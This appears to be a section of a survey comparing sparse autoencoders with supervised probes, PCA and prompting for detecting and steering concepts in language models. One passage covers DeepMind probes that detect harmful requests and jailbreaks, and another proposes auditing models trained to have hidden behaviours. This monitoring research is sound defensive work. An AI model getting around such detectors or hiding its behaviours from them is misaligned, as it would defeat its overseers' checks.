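In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 15 methods, including their own supervised method, ReFT-r1, on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that should have matched it.

The training data for each concept were 144 responses to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them with the concept included, and the Gemma model wrote the other half without it. The detection test also included hard cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For steering, the model had to include the concept while answering unrelated instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency.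 The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve.

| Method | Supervision | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Supervised | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Supervised | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Supervised | 0.938 | 0.543 |
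| Prompting | Unsupervised, but given the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | Unsupervised training, supervised choice | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Supervised | 0.914 | – |
| Trained steering vector | Supervised | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | Unsupervised | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | Unsupervised | 0.695 | 0.165 |
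| PCA | Unsupervised | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | Supervised | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | Supervised | 0.246 | – |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | Supervised | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | Supervised | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Supervised | – | 0.615 |

SAE latents chosen by their descriptions were far worse at detecting concepts than a direction computed from labelled examples, and worse even than a classifier that only counts words. Most of this gap came from the descriptions. The SAEs often had a latent that could detect the concept, but Wu and colleagues couldn't identify it from its description. When they used the labelled examples to choose a latent from the same SAEs, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

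Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Other methods that used labels did not always steer well either. The linear probe, for example, was nearly the best detector but steered worse than PCA. A direction that separates two sets of texts well may have little effect on what the model writes.

The PCA score is weak evidence about PCA. For each concept, Wu and colleagues took the activation vectors from responses that contained it, subtracted their average and used the first principal component. Subtracting the average removes whatever the responses have in common, which may include much of the concept. They found no significant difference when they also included responses without the concept, but they still used only one PCA direction per concept, while each SAE had thousands of latents. They used the labelled examples to choose among those latents, but did not run PCA on general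 text and choose among its components in the same way.

Even with this handicap, PCA was not far behind the SAE in steering. Its win rate against the SAE was 43 percent, counting ties as half a win. Many of these comparisons were probably ties at zero, since PCA averaged only 0.105 out of 2 and the SAE 0.165.

### Probes that combine many latents

In AxBench, a single latent had to detect each concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, let a probe combine up to 128 latents and gave it the same labels as the methods it was compared with. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

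Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The five baselines, also supervised, were logistic regression on the original activations, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a researcher who tries every method on validation data and uses the best one on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The researcher's average test score would have been slightly higher without SAE probes as an option.

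The researchers had expected SAE probes to help most when data was poor, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 percent. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results at any setting. An SAE probe also had no advantage over logistic regression when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.

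SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all, which its description did not indicate.

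Another experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat last-token baselines 2.2 percent of the time, and those that used the whole text beat them 19.6 percent of the time. The latter figure fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

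The researchers compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Probe performance improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is, because it had improved more clearly than probe performance.

### Detecting harmful requests

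In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task with a direct safety use. They trained probes to detect whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. The training set of about 4,000 prompts included jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with kinds of jailbreak and disguise that were absent from training.

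The baseline, a supervised linear probe on the original activations, was nearly perfect even on new kinds of prompt. The SAE probes were also supervised, but no single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the researchers trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

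They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes had the same form and labels as the baseline and could use every dimension, but did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt. The SAE had therefore probably discarded information about harmful intent that no better choice of latents could have recovered.

The comparison slightly favoured the baseline, a linear probe, in one way. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had removed them. Otherwise, the probe might have relied on those differences and generalised less well.

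The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not conclude that SAEs were useless. One question they considered worth pursuing was whether clustering or other dictionary learning methods could achieve similar results with fewer resources.

### Choosing better latents for steering

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They argued that the poor steering scores came largely from how researchers had selected and described the latents. They returned to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums.

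For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the best matches. They then steered the model with each latent and scored the answers as in AxBench. On several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's AxBench scores of about 0.6 on this model, though prompting still scored higher. The original SAE scores had been below 0.2.

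Both better latents and better descriptions contributed to the improvement. With the original Neuronpedia descriptions, the latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than random ones, even when they skipped the step that checked a latent's effect on the output. Their results were similar for SAEs with few and many active latents.

But Jørgensen and Hansen changed the task along with the method. In AxBench, the researchers chose the concepts first, and each method had to steer towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which they had found a well-matched latent. They also took the LoRA scores from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new tags. Prompting scored clearly higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their results show that some SAE latents steer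 well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept someone needs.

The same procedure was not tried on principal components, matrix factors or neurons, but it would work for any of them because it requires only a list of units and their activations on labelled text.

### Why a good probe is compatible with superposition

It would be a mistake to treat the success of labelled probes as evidence that models have no superposition. Suppose that activation vectors are sums of feature directions, and let $m_j^{+}$ and $m_j^{-}$ be the average strength of feature $j$ in texts with and without some concept. The difference between the average activation vectors is

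$$\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-} = \sum_{j} \left(m_j^{+} - m_j^{-}\right) f_j$$

If the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, every other term is zero, and the difference points exactly along the concept's direction, whether the layer has 50 features or 50,000. The labels let a researcher find that direction without finding the others, whereas an SAE has to learn them all together.

Superposition doesn't necessarily make the direction hard to use either. In the earlier estimate for a layer with 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features add interference of about 0.1 to a readout whose signal is 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost always give the right answer. Linear probes should therefore work well on sparse features with or without superposition, and we can't use their success to determine whether superposition is present.

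The equation also shows how a probe can pick up an irrelevant feature. If harmful prompts in the training data end in brackets more often than harmless ones, the bracket feature has a nonzero term and becomes part of the probe's direction.

The results are better evidence against the idea that each useful concept has its own latent, though a missing latent has more than one possible explanation. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many features and the SAE correctly has no latent for it. Or the model may have such a feature that the SAE failed to learn.

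The results also don't show that PCA or clustering would do better. In AxBench, PCA scored below SAEs on both tasks, though the test was poor. Kantamneni and colleagues included principal components among their baselines, but they trained a supervised probe on them. If such a probe uses all the components, PCA has only rotated the activations, and the probe can draw exactly the same boundaries as one trained on the original activations. Its success wouldn't show whether individual components are meaningful.

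### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. For both detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. Someone who can name a concept can usually also write a prompt or collect labelled examples, so SAEs face strong competition. An SAE probe is at a further disadvantage because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

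In other tasks, the goal is to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues call such concepts unknown, even if they are familiar once found. A researcher may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks. Researchers can't train a probe for surprise until they think to look for it, but an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts to check against the number of clicks.

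This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs because of their detection scores, but a weaker reason to prefer them to other unsupervised methods, because PCA, matrix factorisation and clustering also return units that nobody specified. None of the benchmark studies tested whether these methods could discover concepts. The factorisation of AlphaZero's activations and the chess concepts that grandmasters learned show that other methods can do so, but those studies did not include SAEs.

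Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing discovery, and they used supervised baselines. They noticed that one SAE latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the vote disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. A logistic regression trained on the faulty labels also picked out mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't essential to the discovery. But the latent was more accurate than the logistic regression on the examples where the vote contradicted the original label. This makes sense because the latent's direction was learned without labels, so their errors didn't affect it.

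In another dataset, a latent for full stops helped to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have found this without an SAE, because the logistic regression responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. However, a single probe's direction may mix several clues that an SAE can list separately.

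SAEs may do well at discovery because they can have a latent for a rare concept that PCA would rank too low to notice. But their lists of latents are too long to read without automatic descriptions, and AxBench found that those descriptions often led to the wrong latent. A short list of matrix factors avoids this problem but would miss most rare concepts. Which drawback matters more probably depends on how specific the unknown concept is.

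Researchers could test this by training models to have hidden behaviours, as Mack and Turner did. Each method would produce a list of units from the same activations, and someone who did not know the behaviours would inspect a fixed number of units from each list. Each method's score would be the number of hidden behaviours that person found.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of detection, steering or discovery would start by giving every method activations from the same layer and the same text. The comparisons of public SAEs with semi-NMF, and some of those with mixtures of factor analysers, did not use the same text. Smith and colleagues got better results by training on conversations, which suggests that the choice of text matters.

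The methods should also have the same computing budget, including the compute used to describe units and produce labels. Training an SAE takes more compute than finding a supervised direction, but the SAE covers many concepts and the direction only one. Wu and colleagues estimate that 144 labelled examples for one concept cost less than one cent. At that price, labels for 16,000 concepts would cost about $130, so even a large supervised dictionary is affordable if someone can list the concepts.

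The number of units is harder to equalise, because PCA has an upper limit and SAEs do not. One could first compare PCA with an SAE that has the same number of latents, to measure the effect of sparsity, and then enlarge the SAE to measure the effect of extra directions. The 2023 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues could not separate these effects.

A comparison should also fix how many units each method may use on each input. PCA normally uses all its components, while an SAE might use 20 latents. For detection, limiting every probe to the same number of units would remove this difference. The limit could affect the results considerably, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved when they could use more latents, and also when more of the SAE's latents were active. The total number of latents in the SAE mattered relatively little.

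Finally, every method should get the same labels and use them in the same way. AxBench used labelled examples to select SAE latents, and the same examples could be used to select the best principal component, matrix factor, cluster or neuron for each concept.
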